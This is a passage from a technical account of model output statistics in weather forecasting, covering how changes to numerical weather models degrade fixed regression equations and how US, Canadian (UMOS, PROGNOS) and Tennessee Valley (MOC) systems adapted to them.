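A binary's drawback is that the forecast changes abruptly at the cut-off. At a humidity of 69.9% the chance of rain is 26%, and at 70% it is 73%. In 1992 John Jensenius of the laboratory softened this jump with the "grid binary", which applies the cut-off at every grid point of the model and then interpolates the resulting zeros and ones to the station, giving a value anywhere between 0 and 1. In Antolik's illustration, a station with an interpolated humidity of 71% has an ordinary binary of 1 but a grid binary of only 0.21. Grid binaries soon replaced most of the ordinary ones.

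Forecasts of related quantities could contradict each other. Developers made this less common by using the same predictors in the equations for, say, temperature and dew point, as they had done for the classes of ceiling height. If the forecast dew point was still above the temperature, which is physically impossible, the software replaced both with their average.

Twice a day, and later four times, the software interpolated the new model run to the stations, added the latest observations and evaluated the equations. Equations that used observations had backups that did not, in case a report was missing. Finally, the software converted some of the probabilities into a single category. Picking the most probable category produced too many forecasts of clear and overcast skies and too few of the amounts of cloud in between. Developers therefore searched the development sample for threshold probabilities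 that would make each category about as common in the forecasts as in the observations. For rare, important categories, they often chose thresholds that gave more correct warnings but also some false alarms.

### What a model change does to a fixed equation

All this work produces coefficients that describe one version of one model. Suppose that the old model's temperature forecast is $f = y + B + e$, where $y$ is the temperature that occurs, $B$ is the model's bias and $e$ is a random error unrelated to $y$. Let $y$ have mean $\bar y$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $e$ have mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. With a large development sample, least squares gives

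$$\hat y = \bar y + b\,(f-\bar y-B),\qquad b=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

Now the modellers introduce a version with bias $B'$ and random error $e'$, of variance $\tau'^2$, and nobody refits the equation. The error of the corrected forecast becomes

$$\hat y-y = b\,(B'-B)+b\,e'-(1-b)(y-\bar y)$$

and its mean square is

$$b^2(B'-B)^2+b^2\tau'^2+(1-b)^2\sigma^2$$

The first term is the old correction, which is now wrong. If the new model has no bias, the equation still subtracts the old model's bias, and the corrected forecasts are off by $-bB$ on average. The slope is also wrong, because $b$ depends on the old model's error variance. A more accurate model needs a slope closer to 1, so the old equation damps its forecasts too much.

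For a constructed example, let the temperature have a standard deviation of 5 °C, and let the old model be 2 °C too warm with a random error of 2.5 °C, so that $b$ is 0.8. The new model has no bias and half the error variance. The typical (root-mean-square) errors are:

| | Raw forecast (°C) | Old equation (°C) | Refitted equation (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3.20 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| New model | 1.77 | 2.36 | 1.67 |

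Although the model has improved greatly, the MOS forecast has got worse. Nearly all of the added error comes from the obsolete bias correction, which adds 2.56 to the squared error, while the wrong slope adds only 0.22. In an equation with several predictors, the shift in the corrected forecast is the sum of each predictor's change in bias times its coefficient, so the forecast shifts little if the biases of the main predictors stay the same.

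The Weather Service met this problem on a large scale in August 1980, when a new global model replaced the primitive equation model. Some MOS products still used equations fitted to the old model, and the laboratory had warned that the rain probabilities might be misleading. By December forecasters found the guidance unacceptable, and in March 1981 the Weather Service replaced it with guidance from equations fitted to a regional model. Alaska had no such equations and kept receiving the deteriorated forecasts until September 1982. Changing models had done less harm in 1976, when the laboratory put the regional model's output into temperature equations fitted to the primitive equation model. The two models had similar physics, and the forecasts lost little accuracy.

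### The global model change of 2001

The best-documented American case of a model change began on 30 May 2000, when the Weather Service introduced a rebuilt MOS system, based on its global model, for more than 1,000 sites. *The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes*, by Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll, describes what happened when that model changed a year later.

The developers had expected the model to change and tried to prepare for it. The laboratory archived the model's output on a fixed grid of about 95 km, so that a finer model grid would not alter the predictors, and smoothed every field. The development sample for forecasts up to eight days ahead ran from April 1997 to March 2000 and also included older forecasts for every fifth day from 1992 to 1996, so it already mixed several versions of the model. The developers left out only five weeks from the summer of 1998, when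 the model had behaved oddly after an upgrade. They kept the model's own 2 m temperature as a predictor because it was so highly correlated with the observed temperature, although they knew it was sensitive to model changes.

The changes planned for spring 2001 concerned cloud water, the mixing of momentum by cumulus clouds and the handling of hurricanes in the model's initial state. One aim was to stop the model from forecasting tropical storms that never formed. The changes were not meant to alter temperatures over North America. From March the modellers ran the new and old versions side by side, and the laboratory applied the same MOS equations to both outputs and compared the results at about 330 sites.

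In the first test, for March 2001, the new version's temperature forecasts were about 2 °F (1.1 °C) colder at most lead times and clearly less accurate. Forecasts of rain probability and cloud cover did not get worse. The modellers looked for a cause and found an error in how the new version calculated the reflectivity of snow. They corrected it on 14 April and reran February as a second test. The MOS bias moved from about 1 °F too warm to 0.5 °F too cold, and the average error fell slightly, probably because the bias was now closer to zero. In Alaska, however, a cold bias of 1.5 °F appeared, and forecasts beyond five days got worse. The third test, from 14 April to 15 May, again showed a cold bias and some loss of accuracy.

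The new version went into operation on 16 May anyway. The modellers knew that a cold bias near the ground had replaced a warm one in parts of North America, but they judged that removing false hurricane alarms mattered more. The change from a warm to a cold bias was worse for MOS than the removal of a bias in the constructed example, because $B$ and $B'$ had opposite signs. The equations kept lowering temperatures that the model now forecast too low.

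Erickson and colleagues then asked whether the mixed development sample was to blame. They fitted one new set of equations to data from 1997–2000 and another to data from 1999–2000, the most uniform period available. They then applied both sets to the new version's forecasts for the third test period. The equations from the short, uniform sample did worst. Those from 1997–2000 did much better, and almost as well as the operational equations, whose sample was even longer and more mixed. None of the three sets did as well as the operational equations applied to the old model. They conclude that a long sample with many model versions and weather regimes gives the most robust equations. However, the test covers only one month, and both new samples came from before the model change. It shows that a uniform sample from the old version is of little use for the new one, but not how well a short sample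 from the new version would have worked.

There was no time to collect one, since one or two seasons of new output would have been needed and the model might have changed again by then. The laboratory tried correcting the predictors instead. At each grid point it replaced the forecast temperature of the air by

$$T_{\text{corr}} = T_{\text{forecast}} - (T_{\text{prev}} - T_0)$$

where $T_0$ is today's analysed temperature and $T_{\text{prev}}$ is yesterday's 24-hour forecast of it. The bracket is yesterday's error. The idea was that the new model's cold bias established itself within a day and then stayed roughly constant, so that the latest one-day error could stand in for the bias at every lead time. The developers applied the correction both when fitting the equations and when using them. The predictors then had little bias under either version of the model, and $B'-B$ was close to zero.

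Subtracting a single day's error also added noise to the predictor, because that error is partly random. The 2 m temperature had to be dropped as well, since the archive of test runs lacked its starting values. Even so, the new equations reduced the cold bias by about 1.5 °F at all but the shortest lead time. At most lead times they were nearly as accurate as the old equations had been with the old model. They remained accurate and fairly unbiased from 16 May to the end of August. The benefit was smaller at long lead times, where random error was much larger than the bias and the one-day error was a poorer estimate of it.

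### Protecting the equations from the model

By 2001 the laboratory had spent two decades trying to make its equations less vulnerable to model changes, partly by avoiding predictors that those changes were likely to affect. In 1980 and 1981 developers removed predictors taken from the regional model's lowest layer from the temperature and wind equations because they knew that the layer was going to change. John Janowiak had tested the wind equations without these predictors and found no significant loss of quality. In 1990 a parallel run showed that a coming model change would alter the humidity about 9 km up and spoil the cloud forecasts. The laboratory refitted the cloud equations without that predictor and had them in service before the model changed.

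Another way was to run the new model on past dates. The nested grid model, a regional model introduced in 1985, had no stable archive before October 1987, and developers wanted at least two seasons of data. Its modellers agreed to rerun it for the year from October 1986. The reruns took from August to December 1988, and the first MOS equations for the model went into service in July 1989. According to Dallavalle, this was the first time the Weather Service had rerun an operational model to enlarge a MOS sample. Such reforecasts solve the problem at its root, because the whole sample comes from the current model, but they take a great deal of computer time. Antolik thought one or two years of them probably enough for temperature and wind, with longer or mixed samples for rare events. (By 2021 researchers could compare methods on nineteen years of training data.)

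Pooling data from stations over larger regions makes the coefficients more stable but loses some local detail. When a long sample from the new model is unavailable, even a little of its data can help, as Antolik reports for dew point after a new regional model replaced the Eta model in 2006. The hybrid MOS system that followed in December 2008 used equations fitted to the new model for some elements and applied Eta equations to the new model's output for the rest.

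A simpler method keeps the equations unchanged and subtracts the average error of the last 7 to 30 days from the MOS forecast. This responds quickly to a new bias, but Antolik doubted that it would work well in rapidly changing weather. It also suits temperature and wind better than rare events, which may not occur in 30 days. Developers in Canada instead adjusted the equations themselves by weighting data from old and new model versions, and developers in the Tennessee Valley did so by fitting the equations to short recent periods.

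### Would better models make MOS unnecessary?

In 2004, Neilley and Hanson, of the private forecasting company Weather Services International, asked why the Weather Service needed millions of regression equations if removing the bias provides most of the improvement. They divided the work of MOS into removing the average error and a further "statistical correction" for errors that vary with the situation, such as when a model is too cold on cloudy days and too warm on sunny ones. These patterns can be detected only if they stand out from random error. Neilley and Hanson argued that better models had probably reduced systematic errors faster than random ones, some of which come from the observations rather than the model. This would make the patterns increasingly hard to detect. Longer samples would help, but frequent model changes made them unreliable.

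To test this they took forecasts from the Weather Service's global model for 80 large American cities from January to June 2003. They used the first 100 days to estimate the average error and fit the regressions, and the following 50 or so to compare the results. Each regression predicted what was left of the model's error from about 35 candidate predictors. For temperature they also fitted an ordinary MOS equation. Typical errors on the test days were:

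| | Raw forecast | Average error removed | Error regression added | Ordinary MOS regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, days 1–8 (°C) | 2.96 | 2.76 | 3.99 | 3.13 |
| Temperature, day 2 (°C) | 2.44 | 2.34 | 2.54 | 2.28 |
| Rain probability, days 1–8 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.49 | – |
| Wind speed, days 1–8 (m/s) | 2.14 | 2.24 | 1.93 | – |

The third column shows regressions that passed a lenient test of fit. With a stricter test, fewer regressions qualified, and the temperature and rain results moved closer to those of simple bias removal. Neilley and Hanson concluded that simple algorithms and bias correction could often equal or beat regression, though not for wind.

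The striking temperature figures over all eight days come from a test that put regression at a disadvantage. A hundred cases is half of what Glahn and Lowry had considered enough for a station, and 35 candidate predictors offer many chances to fit noise. The fitting period also ended in early April and the test ran into June, so the equations had to extrapolate from winter into early summer, which seasonal equations are designed to avoid. An average error is a single number, so these conditions affect it much less than a set of slopes. Even so, ordinary regression was the best method for temperature on day 2.

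Neilley and Hanson acknowledged that their sample was short and that, by the Weather Service's own scores, its MOS forecasts still beat the raw model. They had also left out the climatological predictors used in Weather Service equations, which they expected would have improved the regressions considerably. However, they cautioned that such predictors pull long-range forecasts towards the seasonal normal, which lowers the average error but may hide the unusual events users most want to know about.

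Their "raw" forecasts also included some postprocessing. They had adjusted the temperatures for station height and calculated the rain probabilities from a logistic function of forecast humidity and rainfall, because the model produced no probabilities. A better model does not remove the need for that step. The study is good evidence against fitting large regressions to a few months of data, but weak evidence against MOS fitted to several years of data.

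### From stations to a grid

By 2004 the Weather Service was issuing its official forecasts as maps on a 5 km grid, which local forecasters edited on screen. The forecasters needed a MOS forecast to start from at every grid point, but most grid points have no weather station. The laboratory tried applying regional equations at each point and found the accuracy and detail unacceptable. It decided to keep the station equations, add as many stations as it could, and spread the station forecasts across the grid. Adding volunteer observers, mountain snow sensors and other networks eventually brought the number of sites to about 11,000.

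The spreading starts from a first guess, which can be a regional equation's forecast, the model's own forecast or the average of all stations. In several passes, the program compares this field with the MOS forecast at each station and adjusts the surrounding grid points to reduce the difference. It also allows for height, using neighbouring stations to work out how the forecast changes with elevation that day. If a station at 200 m has a forecast of 20 °C and one nearby at 1,200 m has 14 °C, a grid point between them at 700 m should get about 17 °C. The program treats land and water points separately, so that a town's forecast temperature is not applied to a lake beside it.

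Gridded MOS went into operation on 15 August 2006 for the 48 contiguous states, and Alaska and Hawaii followed in 2008 and 2010. It is weakest between stations. Where stations are sparse, the map can show a circular blotch around a single site, and the few nearby stations may miss a layer of cold air trapped in a valley. In March 2012 the laboratory found a better solution for rain by fitting equations to rainfall estimates from radar and gauges on a 4 km grid, so that the predictand covered the map.

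The older station products ended when their models did. The regional model of the 1970s ran until February 1996, and the Weather Service withdrew the nested grid model's MOS bulletins in March 2009. The National Blend of Models, which combines corrected forecasts from many models, has since become the usual starting point for the official grids. MOS bulletins from the global model were still being issued in 2025.

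## Updatable MOS in Canada

Canada's weather service introduced MOS in 1986, had dropped it by 1989 and brought it back in 2000 in a form designed to handle changes to the forecast model. Updatable MOS (UMOS) uses ordinary regression equations but refits them about once a week to include the latest forecasts and observations. After a model change, it combines data from the old and new versions, giving the old data less weight as new data accumulate.

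### Three years of MOS and the return to perfect prog

Wilson and Casati, in *Statistical Postprocessing of Operational NWP Output*, trace the Canadian work back to the late 1960s, when perfect prog equations began to supply the national temperature forecasts. Around 1980 a research group under Laurence Wilson developed perfect prog forecasts of precipitation amount in four classes. To produce the probabilities, the group compared REEP with multiple discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sums of predictors that best separate the classes. REEP gave more reliable probabilities and scored slightly better after the first forecast period, while discriminant analysis gave sharper probabilities and somewhat overforecast heavy precipitation. The service chose discriminant analysis because it regarded an exaggerated probability of heavy rain as a useful warning to forecasters, and this preference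 for sharpness later made MOS less attractive to it.

By the early 1980s Canada had enough computer storage for a MOS archive, and its main model changed little. William Burrows's equations for surface wind became the country's first operational MOS product in 1986. MOS forecasts of temperature and the probability of precipitation followed later that year.

For the 1988 Winter Olympics in Calgary, the researchers fitted MOS equations to individual venues, using three winters of observations from the sites. The model's grid spacing was 381 km, so the city, the cross-country course at Canmore and the downhill runs at Mount Allan all lay inside one grid box. The equations turned one large-scale forecast into separate local ones, including winds at the top, middle and bottom of the downhill runs. Wilson and Casati call this probably the best example they have seen of MOS adding local detail to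 a coarse model. However, the weather during the Games was unlike anything in those three winters, and the researchers decided against a full verification, so there are no scores to support this judgement.

By then the models were changing more often, and a second, regional model had been added, which doubled the number of equations and the archive they needed. K. A. Macdonald had already found in 1986 that the MOS wind forecasts got worse when the service ran them on a new model without refitting the equations. The developers concluded that they could not maintain MOS and compared it with perfect prog again to see how much they would lose by going back.

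In 1988 Brunet and colleagues refitted the perfect prog equations to a longer and more accurate set of weather maps. They found that MOS had a smaller advantage over perfect prog than they had expected, and a smaller one than Klein and Glahn had reported in 1974. For forecasts several days ahead they preferred perfect prog, because the damping in MOS equations tended to hide the unusual events that forecasters wanted to see.

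In 1989 Sarrazin and Wilson carefully chose the predictors for perfect prog wind equations, then tuned the finished equations with a small sample of forecasts from the current model. Their forecasts improved on the older MOS forecasts by about 1.5 knots in speed and 7 to 10 degrees in direction. If the model changed, the untuned equations could run until there were enough data to tune them again. By 1989 perfect prog had replaced every MOS product. The service never retuned the wind equations, which ran until 2000 through several model changes. Wilson and Casati say the equations' quality must have fallen, though no forecaster complained.

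By the mid-1990s the perfect prog forecasts were so poor at short range that the developers looked for a way to return to MOS. They tried a Kalman filter, which adjusts the coefficients after each new forecast error, and the updatable scheme that G. H. Ross had proposed in 1987 and 1989. They chose Ross's scheme mainly because it could handle every weather element, whereas the Kalman filter was hard to apply to categories such as cloud amount. They also expected it to be easier to run in daily operations, and it could use many predictors without complications. Work began in 1996, and UMOS went into operation with the 1200 UTC run of 14 September 2000.

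### Fitting equations without the original data

UMOS can refit its equations so often because linear regression does not need the individual cases. The solution $b=(X'X)^{-1}X'y$ uses the data only through $X'X$ and $X'y$, and both are sums over cases. If $x_n$ is the column of predictor values for case $n$, starting with a 1 for the constant, then

$$X'X=\sum_n x_nx_n',\qquad X'y=\sum_n x_ny_n$$

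For each new case, the computer adds one term to each sum. It can then update the regression without keeping the case itself.

The five days of the earlier temperature example gave $n=5$, $\sum f=70$, $\sum y=60$, $\sum f^2=1020$ and $\sum fy=870$. Suppose that on a sixth day the model forecasts 20 °C and the station observes 17 °C. The totals become 6, 90, 77, 1420 and 1210, and the new coefficients are

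$$b_1=\frac{6\times1210-90\times77}{6\times1420-90^2}=\frac{330}{420}=0.786,\qquad b_0=\frac{77-0.786\times90}{6}=1.05$$

The slope has risen from 0.75 because the sixth day was warmer than the 16.5 °C the old equation predicted. The totals are enough to calculate the new slope without the records of the first five days.

Screening regression uses the same kind of table. With the sum of the squared observations, 744 for the first five days, the totals also give the correlation between forecast and observation, and hence the reduction of variance. The computer therefore stores a cross-products matrix of the sums of squares and products for every pair of variables, including candidate predictors that the current equation does not use. For a predictand with 35 candidates, the matrix has 703 distinct entries, and it does not grow as more data are added.

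Discriminant analysis can also use stored sums. For cloud amount, UMOS keeps one matrix for the scatter of the predictors within the four cloud categories and another for the differences between the category averages.

UMOS needs a separate matrix for each combination of station, lead time, season, model run, predictand and model version. With 700 stations, sixteen three-hourly lead times, two seasons and two runs a day, temperature alone requires about 45,000 matrices per model version.

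*Post-Processing at the Meteorological Service of Canada*, by the service's Gagnon and Casati (2016), reports that the developers reduced 177 model variables to 18 candidate predictors for temperature, 33 for the probability of precipitation and 35 for wind. The candidates include the latest observation and the height of the sun. Screening then picks a few for each equation. Unlike the American forward screening, it has a backward step that checks whether a predictor chosen earlier has become redundant. The model's own precipitation is not a candidate for the probability of precipitation. Screening sometimes chose it in early tests, but its statistical behaviour was too unstable to give good forecasts.

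UMOS updates the matrices every day and repeats the screening about once a week, so both the coefficients and the predictors can change. Because the cycle is weekly, the equations change only slightly from one update to the next.

### Blending two versions of a model

When the model changes, UMOS starts a new set of matrices and keeps the old one. Because the matrices are sums, the computer can give every case from one version the same weight by multiplying that version's matrix by a number. The blended equation solves

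$$\big(w_{\text{new}}A_{\text{new}}+w_{\text{old}}A_{\text{old}}\big)\,b=w_{\text{new}}c_{\text{new}}+w_{\text{old}}c_{\text{old}}$$

where $A$ stands for $X'X$ and $c$ for $X'y$ in each version's data. This is the same as minimising the squared errors with each case multiplied by its version's weight.

The developers based the weights on two sample sizes. Below about 30 new cases they thought the new data too few to use at all, and they wanted about 300 cases for a stable equation. New data therefore enter at 30 cases for temperature and wind and 35 for precipitation. The old data leave when the new cases reach 300 for temperature, 325 for wind and 350 for precipitation, whose equations took longer to settle down in experiments. In between, a new case can have a weight of up to 1.6, and the old cases get whatever weight brings the effective sample to 300:

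$$w_{\text{old}}=\frac{300-w_{\text{new}}\,n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{old}}}$$

With 35 new cases at the full weight of 1.6 and 600 old ones, the old weight is $(300-56)/600$, or about 0.41. One new case then counts about as much as four old ones. The new weight has to come down towards 1 as cases accumulate, since at a constant 1.6 the old data would be gone after 188 new cases. (The coefficients depend only on the ratio of the two weights. The total of 300 matters only where a significance test asks for the number of cases.)

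The earlier constructed example, in which a model that is 2 °C too warm gives way to an unbiased one with half the error variance, shows what blending can and cannot do. If the new weight has fallen to 1.3 by the time there are 150 new cases, the blended equation performs as follows on the new model, ignoring sampling error:

| New cases | Weight of a new case | Weight of an old case | New model's share of the sample | Bias after correction (°C) | Typical error (°C) |
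|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 0% | −1.6 | 2.36 |
| 35 | 1.6 | 0.41 | 19% | −1.3 | 2.17 |
| 150 | 1.3 | 0.18 | 65% | −0.6 | 1.79 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1.67 |

With 35 new cases, the equation still subtracts most of a bias that no longer exists, and its error is larger than the 1.77 °C of the new model's raw forecasts. An equation fitted to the 35 new cases alone would do better, with a typical error of about 1.72 °C if the days are independent, but this result is for an equation with one predictor. UMOS chooses several from a list of 18 to 35, and with only 35 cases it could easily fit noise. Thirty-five consecutive days also cover only one part of a season. UMOS keeps the old data to make the equation more stable, although this slows the correction of the bias.

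The transition is long because 300 cases take about two years to collect, according to Gagnon and Casati. Each matrix gains one case a day, and only during its own half of the year. A service that changes its model every year or two will therefore nearly always be using blended equations. If the model changes again during a transition, UMOS drops the oldest version as long as the other two have more than 300 cases between them. Otherwise it keeps the older versions and weights them equally.

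UMOS treats the seasons in much the same way. It uses one set of equations for the warm season, from 23 April to 6 November, and another for the rest of the year. An abrupt switch between them would make the forecasts jump, so for six weeks in spring and six in autumn UMOS blends the warm-season and cold-season matrices before fitting the equations. The height of the sun is also a predictor, and it accounts for some of the change within each season.

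### The model changes of 1998 and 2001

The developers first tested the weighting on a major model change in 1998, before UMOS was operational. The equations responded quickly, and a fairly small amount of new data was often enough to replace all the selected predictors. After that, the coefficients changed a little each week, but the main predictors rarely changed. The total reduction of variance stayed about the same throughout, and on independent data the forecasts remained better than perfect prog for temperature, wind and precipitation. The blending degraded the wind forecasts most. The new model's different grid spacing may have altered the pressure gradients used in the wind equations.

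On 11 September 2001, in the first change after UMOS went into service, the Canadian regional model, a version of the Global Environmental Multiscale (GEM) model, received a new scheme for the exchange of heat and moisture with the ground. According to Vallée and Wilson, in *Updateable Model Output Statistics*, the old scheme assumed one type of surface in each grid box, whereas the new one combined land, water, sea ice and glacier in proportion to their areas. This was likely to affect temperature near the ground, the most direct predictor for a temperature equation.

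Before the change, the new version had run in parallel with the old one for about six weeks, giving UMOS about 35 cases. UMOS also had several hundred cases from the old version, which had been in operation for nearly three years, so the blended equations were ready on the day of the change. As far as the developers knew, no weather service had previously introduced a model together with MOS equations based partly on that model's own output.

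They then compared UMOS with perfect prog and the raw model at about 220 stations over three weeks of September. The raw temperatures were too cold, especially in the afternoon. Perfect prog had a similar cold bias at all but the shortest lead times. UMOS had a smaller, warm bias. It had overcorrected, probably because most of its data came from the old version, whose daily cycle of bias was larger.

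The variance comparison excluded bias by measuring each station against its own average for the three weeks. UMOS explained about 3 percentage points more of the temperature variance than perfect prog at short lead times and 2 points more at 48 hours. Its advantage over the raw model reached 13 points near the time of the overnight minimum.

The gap is wider for wind forecasts made 18 hours ahead. The Heidke skill score in the table is the proportion of the possible improvement over chance that the forecasts achieve.

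| 18-hour wind speed | Right category | Heidke skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 39% | 0.19 |
| Perfect prog | 36% | 0.15 |
| UMOS | 53% | 0.34 |

Some of this gap may come from how the predictand was defined. UMOS forecast the highest speed in a three-hour period, while the other two forecast the speed at a single time, and the developers judged each against its own kind of observation. Much of the gap seems to come from removing bias, since the raw model and perfect prog tended to put strong winds about one category too low. However, UMOS overforecast the lightest category, so the software that writes public forecasts mentioned wind too often.

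For precipitation, UMOS had a slight advantage over perfect prog for the first 18 hours and hardly any after the first day. The two systems used similar predictors, since UMOS left out the model's own precipitation. The finer detail in its other predictors seems to have helped only at short range, before errors in where the model placed the weather made it unreliable. The test lasted three weeks, which is short for rain, and neither system produced many forecasts above 80%.

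Vallée and Wilson isolated the effect of the new data in a longer test, from 3 January to 2 April 2002. They fitted one set of equations only to data from 1995 to March 2001 and another to blended data, refitting the blended set each week. They applied both sets to the new model's output. By 48 hours, both overcorrected the model's cold bias and produced forecasts that were too warm, but the warm bias was smaller with the blended equations. As new data came in, screening also selected the model's surface temperature more often, which suggests that the new ground scheme had made it a better predictor.

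The blended equations predicted the correct cloud category, out of four, more often than the old equations at all sixteen lead times, by between 0.2 and 2.9 percentage points. At 12 hours, the share of correct forecasts rose from 41.4% to 43.1%. The old equations predicted clear skies only 71% as often as they occurred, and the blended ones 80% as often. These gains are modest, but they are a fair measure of what blending added, because the model, stations and days were the same for both sets.

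### Where perfect prog survived

Wilson and Vallée published a fuller comparison of UMOS with perfect prog in 2003. According to Gagnon and Casati's summary, UMOS is more reliable than perfect prog but less sharp. Its forecasts approach the climatological average at longer lead times, while perfect prog stays sharp at all lead times. Perfect prog also has far fewer equations, which need almost no maintenance.

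Canada therefore used both UMOS and perfect prog. In 2016 UMOS supplied temperature, wind, cloud and the probability of precipitation for the first two days. For days three to five it supplied only temperature, and perfect prog supplied precipitation and cloud. On days six and seven perfect prog supplied temperature as well. Its precipitation equations dated from 1987 and used weather maps from 1963 to 1984 on a 381 km grid, although by 2016 the global model had a grid spacing of 25 km. Gagnon and Casati wondered whether the system had become "too much maintenance free".

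Perfect prog also depends on the model more than its definition implies. Where observations are sparse, an analysed map is largely a short forecast from the model in use at the time, so equations fitted to such maps reflect that model's climate. Wilson and Casati recommend refitting the equations to a reanalysis, a long series of past maps made with one modern model.

### Air quality, Austria and Korea

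In 2009 the Canadian developers tried a harder switch, from one air-quality model to another with different chemistry, emissions and vertical levels. *UMOS-AQ* (Antonopoulos, Bourgouin and colleagues, 2009) describes a version of UMOS for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. Its 84 candidate predictors included the air-quality model's own concentrations, the weather and the day of the week, which was included because traffic and industry follow a weekly pattern. The developers limited the equations to an average of two to four predictors.

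The developers switched models in July 2009 with about 100 cases from the new model, which they got by running it on past dates. Old cases stayed in the equations until a station had 250 new ones for the season (Antonopoulos 2010). The new forecasts were hourly and the old ones three-hourly, so the developers copied the three-hourly matrices to fill the hours in between. Antonopoulos and colleagues found no noticeable loss of quality from either step. At most lead times, the corrected forecasts had less bias and smaller errors than the raw model output. Pollution episodes remained difficult to forecast because they are rare and regression damps extreme forecasts. The system became operational in 2010.

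Stauffer, Vergeiner and Mayr (2011) of the University of Innsbruck adapted the design to ECMWF's global model in *The Austrian updateable model output statistic system (A-UMOS)*. Their version covered 1,045 sites and 22 predictands, and used discriminant analysis for six of the predictands. In an example with 600 old cases, they bring in new data at 50 cases rather than 30, drop the old data at 300 and use a maximum weight of 1.66. They report good forecasts up to six days ahead, which correlated with the observations as well during the transitions as at other times. However, correlation would not detect a leftover bias, which is the error that blending removes most slowly.

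A South Korean version blended two quite different regional models. *Development of updateable model output statistics (UMOS) system for air temperature* (2011) reports typical errors of 1.95 to 2.08 °C for it, and average biases between −0.38 and 0.06 °C. The forecasts were slightly better on the coast than inland. But the results depended heavily on the number and type of predictors offered to the screening, so developers still have to choose the candidates, even if refitting and weighting keep the equations up to date. The developers did not consider the system ready for operations.

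### The end of UMOS

UMOS improved temperature forecasts by about as much in its second decade as in its first. In a large sample of Canadian forecasts from 2013, its typical temperature error was about 0.5 °C lower than the raw model's. Wilson and Casati found nearly the same difference in tests from about ten years earlier. Both the model and the corrected forecasts had improved in the meantime. At least for temperature, this is better evidence on whether good models make MOS unnecessary than Neilley and Hanson's few months of data.

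The service nevertheless stopped the UMOS forecasts of precipitation and cloud categories in 2018. It replaced them with smoothed model output, taking the probability of precipitation from the model's forecasts at neighbouring grid points. The smoothed output is easier to maintain, but it does not correct the model's bias or adapt the forecast to a station. In 2013 the UMOS cloud forecasts were right about 15% more often than the raw model. Wilson, who helped design UMOS, and Casati criticise the decision as "lowering standards for the sake of expediency".

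Updating from stored sums takes little computation, but the sums had also become a limitation because they allow only linear methods, as Teakles, Baik and colleagues (2017) point out in *PROGNOS*. Fitting a decision tree, for instance, can require finding the days that had both high humidity and a south wind, and these cannot be identified from totals over all days. The replacement system, PROGNOS, keeps the full series of forecasts and observations for each station, so developers can try other methods on the same records or reweight individual days by season, age or model version.

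PROGNOS forecasts became available in July 2025, and the Meteorological Service of Canada scheduled the UMOS data for withdrawal on 22 October. PROGNOS covers three times as many Canadian stations as UMOS and gives hourly instead of three-hourly forecasts. The service describes the quality of the new forecasts as better than or comparable to that of UMOS.

PROGNOS retains much of the method and still uses multiple linear regression for global temperature forecasts (Environment and Climate Change Canada, *Global Deterministic Prediction System (GDPS) statistically post-processed by PROGNOS-MLR*, 2025). For regional wind speed, the developers first used LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that shrinks coefficients and sets some of them to zero. LASSO performed poorly in moderate to strong winds. The Meteorological Service of Canada therefore announced that it would switch on 22 July 2026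 to LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees and can treat strong winds differently from light ones.

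## Model output calibration in the Tennessee Valley

Model output calibration (MOC) drops the data from an old version of the forecast model within a month, whereas Canada's updatable MOS takes about two years. Mao, McNider and colleagues developed MOC to correct forecasts without needing a long run of them from an unchanged model, so they used only the most recent two to four weeks (*An optimal model output calibration algorithm suitable for objective temperature forecasting*, 1999).

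The predictand is the model's forecast error. For each city, the MOC program calculates the errors by comparing recent forecasts with the observed temperatures. It screens up to 30 candidate predictors, keeps no more than six and fits a linear equation to the errors. It then uses the equation to estimate the error in the new forecast and removes it. The program repeats the selection and fitting each day with the latest data, so the predictors and coefficients can vary by day as well as by city.

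### Regressing the error instead of the observation

MOC models the prediction error directly, but this choice of predictand makes no difference as long as the model's own forecast of the variable is one of the predictors. Statisticians sometimes single out MOC for this choice, as *Space-time calibration of wind speed forecasts from regional climate models* (2019) does in its list of extensions of MOS.

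Take the five-day example again, and let $d=y-f$ be the amount that the correction should add to each forecast. The five values are −1, −2, −1, −3 and −3 °C, and regressing them on the forecast gives

$$\hat d = 1.5-0.25f$$

For a raw forecast of 20 °C the estimated correction is −3.5 °C, and the corrected forecast is 16.5 °C, exactly as before.

The same holds with any number of predictors. If the forecast is one column of $X$, then $f=Xu$, where $u$ has a 1 in that column's position and zeros elsewhere. The coefficients of the error equation are

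$$(X'X)^{-1}X'(y-f)=b-(X'X)^{-1}X'Xu=b-u$$

where $b$ holds the ordinary MOS coefficients. The coefficient of the forecast is lower by 1 and the others are the same. Adding the correction to the raw forecast puts the 1 back.

MOC and MOS can differ when screening leaves out the raw forecast. Neilley and Hanson describe MOC as a regression that forces the raw forecast to have a coefficient of 1, which is accurate in this case. If screening accepts no predictors, MOC returns the raw forecast less its mean error, and MOS returns the sample mean. In the example, a raw forecast of 20 °C would become 18 °C with MOC and 12 °C with MOS.

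Screening is also more likely to leave the forecast out of an error equation. In the example, the forecast explains 94% of the variance of the observations but only 62.5% of the variance of the errors, although the fitted equations are equivalent. On a longer record of temperatures, MOS will nearly always select the forecast among its first predictors, whereas MOC will select it only if the error varies with the forecast.

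MOC assumes the model is correct, apart from a constant, unless recent errors show otherwise. This is a sensible starting point for temperature over the next three days, when forecasts and observations are closely correlated, but a poor one at long lead times, when the correlation is low and the forecast needs damping. This may partly explain why the error regressions in Neilley and Hanson's test did much worse than ordinary regression over eight days but only slightly worse on day 2.

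### The test of summer 1997

Mao and colleagues tested MOC at six urban centres in the Tennessee Valley from 27 June to 30 July 1997. They used forecasts from the Regional Spectral Model (RSM) of the National Centers for Environmental Prediction and scored the maximum and minimum temperatures. Each run started at 0000 UTC and extended to 72 hours.

Averaged over the six sites, MOC reduced the bias by 58% to 98%, the mean absolute error by 40% to 52% and the root-mean-square error by 33% to 46%. The remaining errors were roughly normally distributed around zero. Large errors became less common, especially in the first 48 hours. The difference between the errors before and after correction was statistically significant under a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired values by size and checks whether one sign dominates.

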